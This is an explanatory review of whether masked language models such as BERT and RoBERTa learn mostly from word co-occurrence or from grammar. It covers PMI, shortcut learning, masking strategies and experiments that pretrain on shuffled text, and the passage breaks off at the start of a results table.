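# Word Co-occurrence Statistics and Shortcut Learning in Masked Language Models

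## Masked language models, co-occurrence and shortcuts

A masked language model is a neural network that learns by predicting hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. The best-known example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google trained on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. With a little further training for each task, BERT got the best results of the time on eleven tasks, including question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Later networks that use much the same approach include RoBERTa, a retrained BERT that many researchers have used for experiments, and ModernBERT, an update from 2024.

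Researchers disagree about why masked language model pretraining works so well. Predicting masked words may force a network to learn grammar and some of what sentences mean. Or it may be mostly enough to learn which words occur together, regardless of order, with grammar adding little. The answer affects how we should interpret test scores, because if a network can do well on a reading test using co-occurrence alone, a high score is poor evidence that it understands the text.

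### From hidden words to a classifier

In an example from Devlin and colleagues, training replaces the last word of "my dog is hairy" with a mask symbol, and the network assigns each entry in its vocabulary a probability of being the missing word. The loss is −log p(hairy | my dog is ___), so each update slightly raises the probability of the original word. BERT's training procedure selects 15% of positions for prediction. It replaces 80% of those with the mask symbol and 10% with a random word ("my dog is apple"), and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. The procedure uses this mixture because the mask symbol never appears when people later use the network for a task. Since any visible word might be a substitute, the network has to build a context-dependent representation of every word, not only the masked ones.

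BERT splits text into tokens, which are whole words when the words are common and pieces of words when they are rarer. Its WordPiece vocabulary has 30,000 entries, and it splits "flightless" into "flight" and a continuation piece, "less". ModernBERT uses byte-pair encoding, which builds pieces by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, and its vocabulary has 50,368 entries. Segmentation lets a fixed vocabulary cover nearly any string, but it also makes some masked tokens easy to predict. BERT's masking ignores word boundaries, so it can hide "less" while leaving "flight" visible, and that one neighbouring piece is strong evidence for the hidden one.

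BERT is a transformer, a network whose layers update each token's vector (a list of numbers) with a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the tokens in the passage. The mixing step does not depend on the tokens' positions, so BERT adds a position embedding, a different learned vector for each position, to each token's own vector. ModernBERT instead rotates vectors by an angle that depends on position. Without any position information, the network receives a bag of words, meaning the words of the text without their order.

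All of this is pre-training, which needs text but no labels. Fine-tuning comes next. To fine-tune BERT as a classifier for a task with K labels, one adds a single layer of K × H weights, where H is the length of BERT's vectors, and continues training the whole network on labelled examples. This takes an hour or less on one of Google's cloud processors. Every weight can change during fine-tuning, so a finished classifier's abilities may come from either stage. Better gap-filling also does not guarantee a better classifier. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) trained such networks on up to 8.8 trillion tokens, and scores on classification and document search levelled off at around 1 to 2 trillion while the prediction loss kept falling.

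Chatbots use a different design, the decoder, which predicts text from left to right. Encoders, which read text in both directions at once, are still widely used in 2025 and 2026. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024), the ModernBERT paper, lists document search, classification, detecting toxic prompts and routing queries as uses. Park and colleagues add filtering training data and scoring answers for reinforcement learning. In the matched comparison that *NeoMME* (2026) cites, encoders did better on classification and search, while decoders did better on generating text.

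### Grammar or word company

The distributional hypothesis, which goes back to the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth in the 1950s, holds that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. "Cat" and "dog" both appear near "fed", "vet" and "fur", and a program that has only counted neighbours will place them close together. A common way to do the counting is pointwise mutual information, which Bailey, Meyer and Aeron (2017), in *Word Embeddings via Tensor Factorization*, write as

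PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The numerator is the probability that both words appear in the same short window of text, in either order, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. The value is zero when the words appear together as often as chance predicts and positive when they appear together more often. Many word embeddings (vectors that represent word meanings) from before BERT come from compressing a large table of these values.

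Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, place BERT in this line. They derive it in four steps from word2vec, a 2013 embedding method that scores one word against one neighbour: splitting words into pieces, taking the whole sentence as context, replacing the pairwise score with a deep network that receives all of the context at once, and adding data and computing power. The derivation is partly tongue-in-cheek, and the third step matters most, since a deep network could well compute grammatical relations while making its prediction.

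Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, argued that BERT processes language in roughly the same order as older software, which tagged the parts of speech, parsed the sentence, worked out who did what to whom, and then decided which expressions referred to the same thing. They froze BERT's weights and trained small classifiers to read each kind of information off its layers. On average, the information became available in roughly the traditional order, with parts of speech early and coreference late, but individual sentences could differ. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers first labelled Toronto a place, and settled on an organisation (the team) only after they had identified it as the thing smoked. Tenney and colleagues stressed that finding a pattern in the layers does not reveal how the network uses it. They also found that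 the first few layers were enough for most examples, which they attributed to guesses from shallow statistics.

Sinha and colleagues argue instead that masked language models succeed mostly because they capture co-occurrence. Their main evidence is that RoBERTa still does well on many tasks after pre-training on sentences with shuffled words. The two explanations can overlap because grammar affects word statistics. English subjects, for example, usually come before their verbs, and statistics that include word position would capture that pattern. The explanations differ when co-occurrence means only which words appear together, in any order, and this is the version Sinha and colleagues test.

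This version leaves out word order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" both reduce to the bag {bites, dog, man}. Every count taken from the bag, whether of single words, pairs or the full trio, is the same for both sentences, so these counts cannot be used to tell who was bitten. The problem also occurs in ordinary software. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) report in *PAWS* that paraphrase detectors failed to distinguish "flights from New York to Florida" from "flights from Florida to New York".

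Filling a gap can require less knowledge of word order. If the first word of "dog bites man" is hidden, the remaining words, {bites, man}, still suggest "dog"; if the first word of "man bites dog" is hidden, {bites, dog} suggests "man", though less firmly. A network could get both right without representing who does the biting. Other gaps require structure. In "the keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", the nearest noun suggests "is", and only the subject, "keys", indicates "are". How often each kind of gap occurs in ordinary text matters a good deal to the dispute, and a low average loss does not reveal it.

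### Meanings of "higher-order"

Sinha and colleagues credit *higher-order* co-occurrence in particular. The phrase has nothing to do with word order, and authors use it for different things.

In the strict sense, it means a regularity among three or more words that cannot be worked out from the pairs. Suppose a toy corpus has four equally common kinds of sentence: one contains only word A, one only B, one only C, and one all three. Each word appears in half the sentences and each pair in a quarter, as chance predicts, so every pairwise PMI is zero. But all three words appear together in a quarter of the sentences, where chance predicts an eighth. A program that kept only pair counts would miss this.

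Three words can appear together often without any dependence beyond their pairwise links. Suppose B appears in half the sentences, and A and C each appear, independently of one another, in 80% of the sentences with B and 20% of those without. All three then appear together in 32% of sentences, more than in the first corpus, although the links A–B and B–C account for the whole effect. *Higher-order statistical structure in perfume item combinations beyond a pairwise maximum-entropy model* (2026), a study of items listed together in descriptions of perfumes, makes the general point that triplet counts alone cannot separate the effects of pairwise links from patterns that pairs fail to explain. The three-way PMI of Bailey and colleagues, log [ p(x, y, z) / (p(x) p(y) p(z)) ], has the same limitation and is higher for the second toy corpus (log 2.56) than for the first (log 2).

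It is uncertain whether language has much structure beyond word pairs. Bailey and colleagues built embeddings from three-way co-occurrence values and tested them on picking the odd word out of a list. Their embeddings scored 36.0% when the test compared words in threes, against 31.9% for the best embedding built from pairs. When it compared words in twos, the scores were 43.7% and 42.9%. Some of the advantage may come from pair information, which three-way values also contain. *Orthogonalized ALS* (2017), which also tried to build embeddings from triplet counts, raises the possibility that words close together in a text have too little structure beyond pairs for such methods to exploit.

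Lemaire and Denhière (2008), in *Effects of High-Order Co-occurrences on Word Semantic Similarity*, use the term differently, for an indirect link through shared neighbours. "Microprocessor" and "quantum" may never appear together, but both appear with "computer". In 24 million words of the newspaper *Le Monde*, they found 131 uses of "internet" and 94 of "web", but no co-occurrence of the two. They also fed French children's texts, a paragraph at a time, to a program that computes word similarity. For the French words for "buy" and "shop", direct co-occurrences raised the similarity by 0.73, links through shared neighbours by 0.11 and longer chains by 0.03, while paragraphs containing only one of the words lowered it by 0.29. Each link in such a chain is a pair of co-occurring words, so pair counts are enough to learn the chain. The numbering also varies between papers. *Second-order Co-occurrence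 Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling* (2019) treats a shared neighbour as first-order overlap, while Lemaire and Denhière call it second-order co-occurrence.

Sinha and colleagues use the phrase loosely, for whatever remains when the words of a sentence stay together but lose their order. This includes pairs of words, trios and all larger groups. An experiment that shuffles words in this way can show that a network performs adequately without natural word order in pre-training, but not that it needs anything beyond pairs.

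### Artefacts and shortcuts

A network can learn misleading regularities from both pre-training text and labelled task data. In pre-training text, the regularities hold between words. "Penguin" makes "flightless" likely, so a network that relies on this association will correctly fill the gap in "the penguin is a ___ bird" but may well get "the robin, unlike the penguin, is a ___ bird" wrong. In task data, a regularity can hold between a word and a label. If the people who wrote a dataset of sentence pairs often produced contradictions by putting "not" in the second sentence, then "not" predicts the label "contradiction" regardless of the first sentence, and a classifier that receives only the second sentence can beat chance. Unlabelled text cannot contain this regularity, but pre-training may still affect how readily a network learns it.

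An artefact is a regularity that comes from how people made a dataset rather than from the ability they wanted to test. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the dataset because of an artefact and fails where the artefact is absent. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) classify decision rules by the data on which they work. Some rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on new examples from the same source. Shortcuts work on those new examples too and fail only on data that differ systematically, where the intended rule still works.

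In their toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance when the layout changed, because it had learned to use location instead of shape. The usual test on a random held-out part of the data could not have exposed this, because those images have the same layout.

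A co-occurrence regularity is not in itself an artefact. The association between "dog" and "bites" is a fact about dogs and about English, and human readers use it too. Geirhos and colleagues stress that many opportunities for shortcuts come from natural relationships like this. Cows do mostly stand on grass, but a network that relies on the grass will miss a cow on a beach. Grass becomes a shortcut when a dataset has so few cows elsewhere that a network can, by detecting grass alone, score well on a test meant to measure cow recognition. The same statistic can therefore be a shortcut for one task and legitimate knowledge for another. For example, a search engine works as intended when it treats "internet" and "web" as near-equivalents because they appear in similar contexts.

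### The tasks, and a common measure

Most of the relevant experiments use a small set of English tasks. MNLI, QNLI, RTE, QQP, SST-2 and CoLA belong to GLUE, a benchmark collection from 2018. MNLI, ANLI and RTE are natural language inference (NLI) tasks, which involve deciding how a premise relates to a hypothesis.

| Task | What the network has to decide | Chance score |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whether a premise entails, contradicts or leaves open a hypothesis, across many genres | 33 |
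| ANLI | The same, on examples from three rounds in which people wrote against a model | 33 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 50 |
| RTE | Whether one text entails another, with only about 2,500 training examples | 50 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 50 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 50 |
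| CoLA | Whether a sentence is acceptable English | 0 (a correlation, not an accuracy) |
| PAWS | Whether two sentences with largely the same words are paraphrases | 50 |
| WinoGrande | Which of two candidates fills a blank in a sentence | 50 |

Researchers built ANLI, PAWS and WinoGrande to make shortcuts harder to exploit. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes a loop in which people write examples to fool the current model, then researchers train a new model and start another round. For PAWS, Zhang and colleagues produced 108,463 pairs by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back. Models trained on older paraphrase data scored below 40% on these pairs, and adding PAWS examples to the training data raised scores to as much as 85%. This gain does not show whether the models learned about word order or about regularities peculiar to PAWS.

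According to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), WinoGrande's makers filtered the dataset by repeatedly training sets of simple classifiers on RoBERTa's representations of the examples and discarding examples that more than 75% of the classifiers got right. This left 12,282 of about 44,000 examples. People score 94% on the task, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

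Raw scores do not compare well across these tasks, because guessing earns 50 on some and 33 on others. The share of above-chance accuracy kept, R, corrects for that:

R = 100 × (altered score − chance) / (original score − chance)

On QNLI, Sinha and colleagues' RoBERTa reaches 92.45% accuracy after pre-training on ordinary text and 89.05% after pre-training on shuffled sentences. Chance is 50%, so R is 100 × 39.05 / 42.45, or 92. For CoLA, the formula uses correlations instead of accuracies, and chance is zero.

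A model can beat chance without any pre-training, though. Sinha and colleagues also fine-tuned a RoBERTa that started from random weights. It scored 62.17 on QNLI, an R of 29, and 81.53 on QQP, an R of 76 (the ordinary model scored 91.25 on QQP). A high R on QQP is therefore much weaker evidence about pre-training than the same R on QNLI.

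## What the masking objective teaches in theory

Pre-training adjusts a masked language model's weights only to increase the probability the model assigns to the hidden words. The loss determines what a perfect learner would learn. A real network falls short of that, and which regularities it learns first depends on its architecture and on which words the training procedure hides.

### The ideal prediction

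For a hidden word x and a context c, meaning the visible words in their positions, the loss is −log q(x | c), where q is the probability that the network assigns. Training minimises the average over the whole corpus:

L = E [ −log q(x | c) ]

Suppose "she fed the ___" occurs many times in a corpus, and the missing word is "dog" in 60% of cases, "cat" in 30% and "baby" in 10%. The network's input is identical each time, so its prediction has to be identical too. If it assigns 90% to "dog" and 5% to each of the others, its average loss is 1.26. Probabilities of 60, 30 and 10% bring the loss down to 0.90, and no other prediction does better. More generally, the average loss for a context is

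H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the true distribution of the missing word. The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the word is, and the network cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the prediction is from the truth, and it is zero only when q equals p. Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, use this to show that masked training, in the limit, teaches the probability of each hidden word given whichever words are visible. *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (2026) has a matching result for masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in a fully masked passage over several steps.

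This result supports neither side of the dispute over grammar. A predictor that receives only the bag of visible words cannot get its average loss below H(x | bag). One that also receives their order can reach H(x | bag, order), which is lower by the amount of information that order adds about the hidden word. If order adds any information, the ideal predictor uses it. The loss therefore does not imply that masked language models rely mostly on co-occurrence. That claim depends on order adding little information in ordinary text, or on that information being hard for a network to learn.

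### Word2vec with a larger context

The derivation of BERT that Sinha and colleagues give starts from word2vec's formula for the probability of a target word t near a context word w:

p(t | w) = exp(f(t, w)) / Σ exp(f(t′, w))

Here f is the dot product of the two words' vectors, and the sum runs over every word t′ in the vocabulary. Because that sum is slow to compute, word2vec learns an easier task, telling real neighbours from words drawn at random. With k random words for each real neighbour, the odds that a pair is real are p(t, w) / (k p(t) p(w)). The ideal dot product is the logarithm of those odds, PMI(t, w) − log k. Word2vec therefore comes close to compressing a table of PMI values.

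Splitting words into pieces shrinks the vocabulary enough to make the full sum affordable. With C(t), the whole sentence without the target, as the context and a stack of attention layers, g, in place of the dot product, the formula becomes:

p(t | C(t)) = exp(g(t, C(t))) / Σ exp(g(t′, C(t)))

This is the form of BERT's prediction.

The resemblance proves little, since g could parse the sentence before computing its prediction. None of the four steps adds position embeddings, so the derivation, taken literally, leads to a network that receives a bag of words, whereas BERT also receives positions.

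A similar caution applies to a formula from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*. In a well-trained model, the score of word x in context c is approximately

PMI(x, c) + log p(x) + λ(c)

The middle term is the word's overall frequency, and λ(c) depends only on the context, so it cancels out when the network turns scores into probabilities. BERT thus does learn pointwise mutual information, but between a word and an entire ordered context. "Are" has a high value with "the keys to the cabinet ___ on the table" because of a rule of grammar. (When Li and colleagues go on to speak of higher-order co-occurrence, they use the phrase loosely, for contexts that become similar because they share words.)

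### A regularity that pairs miss

Consider a corpus of four equally frequent sentences: "red ball rolls", "red cube rests", "blue ball rests" and "blue cube rolls". Each word appears in half of the sentences, and any two words from different slots appear together in a quarter, as chance predicts, so every such pair has a PMI of zero. "Rolls" and "rests" are equally likely given "red" alone or "ball" alone, but "red" and "ball" together make "rolls" certain. This doesn't depend on word order, since shuffling a sentence keeps the same three words together.

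A predictor that adds up a separate score for each visible word cannot learn this pattern. If a positive total means "rolls" and a negative total means "rests", the totals for red + ball and blue + cube must both be positive, so the four scores must add up to more than zero. But the totals for red + cube and blue + ball must both be negative, so the same four scores must add up to less than zero. No scores can satisfy both conditions. The predictor's lowest possible loss is log 2, or 0.69, which it reaches by giving each verb 50%. The ideal loss is zero. A deep network doesn't have this limit because it can combine words before it scores them. The pattern is higher-order co-occurrence in the strict sense, and a network could learn it without any grammar.

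Masked training has a different limitation when it hides several words at once, because the loss scores each gap separately and does not penalise mismatched words. If it hides both words after "red", the ideal network gives "ball" and "cube" 50% each in the first gap, and "rolls" and "rests" 50% each in the second. Multiplying these probabilities gives "red ball rests" 25%, although the corpus never contains it.

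Torroba Hennigen and Kim measured this effect in BERT by hiding two adjacent tokens in sentences from an NLI dataset. Multiplying BERT's two separate predictions gave a perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among) of 74.7 per token. When they instead hid one of the two tokens at a time and built the joint distribution that best fitted BERT's predictions, perplexity fell to 21.6. BERT had therefore learned a good deal about how the two tokens depend on each other, but this information is lost when it fills both gaps at once. *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) describes the same problem in text generators that fill several gaps in parallel.

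The experiment also suggests that BERT falls short of the ideal. Its one-at-a-time predictions appear to be inconsistent, meaning that no single joint distribution produces all of them. Reconciling them sometimes improved single-word predictions. For the larger BERT and randomly chosen pairs, perplexity fell from 9.5 to 8.6 on the NLI sentences, though it rose slightly on news summaries.

### Simple interactions come first

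Counting every combination of three or more words in a large corpus is not feasible, so it is hard to check directly whether networks learn such regularities. To get around this, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, built networks that can represent interactions only up to a chosen order. The order is the number of tokens involved, including the hidden one.

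The building block is factored attention, which learns one fixed weight for each pair of positions, regardless of which words are there. In an ordinary transformer, the weight between two tokens also depends on what the tokens are. A single layer of factored attention predicts the hidden token by adding up one contribution from each visible token, much like the predictor that failed on the toy corpus. Within the family of distributions under study, it can match only those with no interactions beyond pairwise ones, and it can match all of those.

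To capture higher-order interactions, Rende and colleagues stacked layers and squared the values passing between them. Squaring a sum creates products, since (a + b)² contains 2ab. In the toy corpus, let "red" and "ball" count as +1 and "blue" and "cube" as −1. One layer adds colour and shape, and squaring the result gives 4 for "red ball" and "blue cube" and 0 for the other two combinations. The next layer only has to associate the high value with "rolls". Two layers therefore capture an interaction among three tokens, two visible and one hidden. Each further squaring doubles the number of visible tokens a product can contain, so with n layers the maximum is 2^(n−1). Including the hidden token, the maximum order is 2^(n−1) + 1, which is 2 for one layer, 3 for two layers, 5 for three, 9 for four and 33 for six. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input forward unchanged, keep the simpler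 interactions available.

They first tested these networks on artificial sequences of 20 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of ten, in which tokens interacted only in groups of four. A one-layer network reached the loss of the best possible pairwise approximation and improved no further. A two-layer network reached the loss of the best three-way approximation, and a three-layer network recovered the full pattern. The three-layer network's loss levelled off at the pairwise value, fell, levelled off again at the three-way value, and then fell to the minimum. The weights of its last layer changed first, then those of the middle layer, then those of the first.

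A simplified calculation for two layers suggests why. The skip connection gives the last layer direct access to the input, so it can start learning pairwise patterns at once. The first layer affects the output only through a squared term, so if its weights start at zero, the gradient there is zero and small changes to the weights make almost no difference. Three-way patterns in the data can make this point unstable, so a small disturbance grows and the first layer begins to learn. The calculation treats tokens as single numbers and does not predict how long each stage lasts.

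For real text, Rende and colleagues made "clones", imitations of a corpus that keep interactions only up to a given order. They trained a factored network on the corpus, then repeatedly masked one token in a real passage and used the network to propose a replacement. An acceptance rule favoured passages the network scored highly. On TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written children's stories, the two-layer network produced phrases such as "very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". They then trained a standard four-layer BERT-like model on the original text and tracked its loss on each clone. Once the model has learned everything up to order three, its loss on the third-order clone should stop falling while its loss on higher-order clones continues to fall.

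On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the losses on all the clones were close for about 20 passes through the data. After about 60 passes, the losses on the low-order clones levelled off, but the loss on the high-order clone was still falling. On TinyStories, the third-order clone improved little after 10,000 training steps and the ninth-order clone improved little after 30,000, while the 33rd-order clone was still improving at 100,000. A small model that predicted the next token showed the same sequence.

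These results are evidence that BERT-like models learn interactions among more than two tokens, and that they learn them late in training. Because factored attention assigns its weights by position, the results are not evidence about unordered co-occurrence. A pairwise interaction can be "this word two places before that one", which includes some word order. The WikiText vocabulary had only 500 entries, so most words must have been split into several pieces, and many low-order interactions probably reflect spelling. The clones also start from real passages and may keep some of the original structure, as Rende and colleagues acknowledge.

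Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the general picture, mostly for networks that predict the next token. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, studied a simplified transformer that has to predict each token from the few before it. The gradient almost vanishes near solutions that use too few of the preceding tokens, which would explain why training slows there. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) finds a term in the gradient that equals the average probability that one token precedes another, so a co-occurrence statistic directly affects how the weights change. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) analyses parity, the problem of telling whether a set contains an odd or even number of ones, and shows that the gradient signal weakens rapidly as more variables interact. The toy corpus is a small parity problem, since the verb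 depends on whether colour and shape match.

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of how models develop during training, accepts that networks learn simple statistics first but suggests that this may be only because they favour frequent patterns. In natural data, frequent patterns may tend to be simple. The experiments with clones do not distinguish a preference for frequent patterns from a preference for simple ones.

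### Local clues and wasted training

If networks learn easy regularities first, masking too many tokens that are easy to guess may waste training. *PMI-Masking* (Levine, Lenz and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument against BERT's practice of masking tokens at random. In its example, a sentence about matrices contains the word "eigenvalue", which the tokeniser splits into "e", "igen", "val" and "ue". A network can guess a masked "igen" from the rest of the word, without using the rest of the sentence.

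To test this, they trained BERT models with smaller vocabularies, which break more words into pieces. They compared hiding single tokens with hiding all the pieces of a word together. The scores below are for SQuAD2.0, a test in which the model must find the answer to a question in a paragraph or recognise that the paragraph doesn't contain it.

| Vocabulary size | Tokens per word | Score, hiding single tokens | Score, hiding whole words |
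|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.08 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.22 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.06 | 72.8 | 77.6 |

Some loss is expected in both columns, because a fixed number of tokens covers less text when words break into more pieces. But the drop was 6.5 points with single tokens and only 2.1 with whole words.

The same problem arises between words. "Lumpur" is easy to guess after "Kuala", and English has millions of such collocations. Levine and colleagues therefore hid whole collocations at once, which required a way to find them. Plain three-way PMI ranks "Kuala Lumpur is" far above "editor in chief", only because "Kuala Lumpur" is such a strong pair. Their measure considers every way of cutting the phrase into shorter pieces and keeps the lowest value:

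PMI(w₁ … wₙ) = min over cuts of log [ p(w₁ … wₙ) / product of the pieces' probabilities ]

"Kuala Lumpur is" falls from about 43,000th place among three-word phrases to 1.6 millionth, and "editor in chief" rises from 210,000th to 33,000th. The measure finds strongly connected phrases, but like plain three-way PMI, it does not isolate strict higher-order structure.

"PMI-Masking: Principled Masking of Correlated Spans" uses a list of 800,000 collocations of two to five words, which covered about half of the tokens in the training text. After a million training steps, a model trained by hiding these collocations scored 81.4 on SQuAD2.0, against 79.6 for one trained by hiding random single tokens. On RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions from Chinese school examinations, it scored 68.4 against 66.2. Hiding random stretches of text worked better than hiding single tokens, and with longer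 training on the same data it matched hiding collocations on SQuAD2.0. With more data, hiding collocations kept its lead.

The collocation model was the better model, but it was much worse at filling single gaps, with a perplexity of 21.9 compared with 3.0 for the model trained with randomly masked tokens. Part of the difference arose because the collocation model rarely had to predict one word of a fixed phrase during training. Even so, perplexity on single gaps was a poor guide to usefulness. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) similarly argues that a language model's loss falls as soon as it learns one easy feature of an example, even if it has not learned the deeper ones.

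Levine and colleagues call these local clues shortcuts, using the term more broadly than the earlier definition, since the clues are not artefacts of a dataset. Their results also do not settle what role grammar plays, because a network that can no longer rely on neighbouring pieces has to use the wider context, but might use it only to work out the topic.

### From statistical links to syntactic ones

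Zhang and Hashimoto (2021), in *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, took a more favourable view of random masking. They began with the popular explanation that it helps because filling some gaps amounts to practice at later tasks. Filling the gap in "I ___ this movie" with "like" or "hate", for instance, is close to judging sentiment. But most gaps do not resemble a later task in this way. In "I like ___ movie", the missing word "this" has no bearing on sentiment.

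In one study, researchers gave BERT extra masked training on text for three classification tasks: sentiment, news topic and extreme partisanship. One version hid only words relevant to the task, such as emotional words for sentiment. Another hid only the remaining words, and a third hid words at random. Hiding relevant words worked best. Hiding words at random also helped, but its results were much closer to those of the version that never hid relevant words. Even that version beat BERT without the extra training, so predicting words unrelated to the task must teach something useful.

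Zhang and Hashimoto propose that they teach which words depend directly on each other. Plain PMI is a poor measure of this. "Goalkeeper" and "referee" often appear together because both belong to football, even when no grammatical relation links them. Conditional mutual information corrects for the shared topic by asking how much one word reveals about another once the rest of the sentence is known:

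I(xᵢ; xⱼ | rest) = E [ log p(xᵢ | xⱼ, rest) − log p(xᵢ | rest) ]

If the rest of the sentence already shows that the subject is football, "referee" adds little information about "goalkeeper". The topic's remaining influence is provably at most twice the uncertainty about the topic given the other words. The error in a model's estimate of conditional mutual information is also provably no larger than the average KL divergence between its predictions and the true distribution. Training can reduce only this part of the loss, so a model with a sufficiently low loss must represent these dependencies accurately.

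They then tested whether the dependencies match grammar. For each of 389 *Wall Street Journal* sentences of up to ten words, they used BERT's predictions to estimate the conditional mutual information between each pair of words, then connected the words in the tree whose links had the highest total. The score is the percentage of links that agree with linguists' annotations, ignoring direction.

| Method | Links correct (%) |
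|---|---|
| Random tree | 28.5 |
| Plain PMI | 33.9 |
| Joining each word to the next | 54.1 |
| An established parser that learns without annotations (2004) | 55.9 |
| Conditional mutual information from BERT | 58.7 |

BERT beats linking neighbouring words by less than five points, but the two methods get different links right. BERT found 59% of the links between verbs and their direct objects, compared with 30% for linking neighbours, and 43% of the links between items joined by a conjunction, such as "A and B", compared with 8%. It did much worse on numbers, at 51% compared with 93%. Some of its errors make statistical sense, such as linking "or" to "either".

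The experiment weakens the contrast between co-occurrence and grammar, since a measure of statistical dependence recovers part of the syntax. It does not show that unordered co-occurrence is enough to recover syntax, because plain PMI barely beat random trees and BERT's estimates come from a model that saw natural word order in both training and testing. The results also fit with those of Levine and colleagues, since dependencies between words can be worth learning even if random masking spends too much time on the easiest ones.

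### Whether distribution can supply meaning

On some views, a network could learn all of these statistics and still understand nothing. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. In their thought experiment, a highly intelligent octopus taps the cable through which two people on separate islands exchange messages. It learns the patterns well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. But it has never encountered the things the messages are about, so when the other person is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful answer.

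One reply is that text contains a good deal of information about the world. Sinha and colleagues raise this as one of two possible explanations for their finding that pre-training on shuffled text lowers performance only slightly. The tests may be too easy, or human understanding may depend less on sentence structure than researchers assumed and more on the structure of the world, much of which can be inferred from how words are distributed. If the toy corpus describes a real room, a network trained on it learns that the red ball and the blue cube are the objects that roll, which is true of that room.

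The same corpus also illustrates the objection. Swapping "red" with "blue" and "ball" with "cube" throughout leaves the same four sentences, so their distribution cannot show which word stands for which colour or shape. A large corpus has far fewer symmetries of this kind, because "red" also appears with "blood" and "blue" with "sky". Each word then has a distinct distribution, and the dispute is over whether learning that distribution, without any contact with colours, counts as knowing what the word means.

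Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* that distribution is enough for reasonably human-like use of language, because language models achieve this and must have learned whatever they know from sequences of symbols alone. They accept that distribution does not convey all memories, feelings and perceptions well. A model cannot see the letter "c", for example, though it can learn from a description that the letter is round with a gap on the right. Bender and Koller could answer that human-like use is not the same as understanding. For the question of co-occurrence, it matters more that the sequences are ordered. Even if distribution is enough for meaning, unordered co-occurrence may not be.

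## Pre-training on shuffled text

If word order adds little to what a masked language model learns, removing it from the training text should do little harm. Sinha and colleagues tested this by pre-training the same network on several altered versions of one corpus, then fine-tuning each copy on ordinary task data and comparing the scores.

### Removing order from a corpus

Sinha and colleagues pre-trained RoBERTa-base, which has 12 layers and 125 million weights, on 16 gigabytes of English text from Wikipedia and a collection of books. Each run made 100,000 updates and took up to three days on 64 graphics processors. They ran each main version three times from different random starts. The public RoBERTa was trained on ten times as much text with five times as many updates, so they compared the altered versions with their own *natural-order model*, trained on the unaltered corpus with the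 same settings.

For the *word-shuffled model*, a program shuffled the words of every sentence, repeating the shuffle until no word was in its original position. For example, "the old dog chased a cat" could become "cat the chased old dog a". Of the 720 possible orders of these six words, 265 meet this condition (the paper's formula, (N − 1)!, gives 120, which is too low). Shuffling keeps all the words of a sentence together, so it preserves every co-occurrence within the sentence. Some neighbouring words also stay adjacent by chance, as "old dog" does here, so the text keeps some of its original order.

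The program can also keep short runs of words intact. To keep pairs, it picks two neighbouring words at random, such as "old dog", and joins them into one unit, then repeats this with words not yet joined, such as "a cat". Shuffling the four units "the", "old dog", "chased" and "a cat" can give "chased a cat the old dog". To keep runs of four, it might join "old dog chased a", which leaves three units and only two permitted orders, "cat the old dog chased a" and "old dog chased a cat the". Sinha and colleagues trained separate models on text with runs of two, three and four words kept intact.

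Other versions removed more. The *passage-shuffled model* trained on neighbouring sentences joined into passages of up to 512 tokens, RoBERTa's maximum input length, with the words shuffled across the whole passage. The *no-position model* trained on natural sentences but had no position embeddings in pre-training or fine-tuning. The *word-frequency model* trained on words drawn at random from the whole corpus according to their frequency, which removes co-occurrence as well as order. The sampling treated names as single units, so a phrase like "New York" could survive. The *random-start model* had no pre-training at all.

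The program used the same random seed for every sentence, so it rearranged all sentences of a given length in the same way, and a network could in principle learn to undo this. To check, Sinha and colleagues pre-trained another word-shuffled model with varied seeds. A network that had relied on undoing the rearrangement should have done worse, but the new model scored higher on both MNLI (82.9, against 82.6 for the first model) and PAWS (92.0, against 89.7). The check may be weaker than it sounds, because the paper says in one place that the seed changed with every sentence and in another that it changed only with each fifth of the corpus.

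### Task scores

The table gives average scores after fine-tuning on natural sentences. In MRPC, which is also part of GLUE, the model must decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. The scores are accuracies, except on CoLA, where they are correlations multiplied by 100.

| Task | Natural-order | Word-shuffled | Passage-shuffled | No-position | Word-frequency | Random-start |
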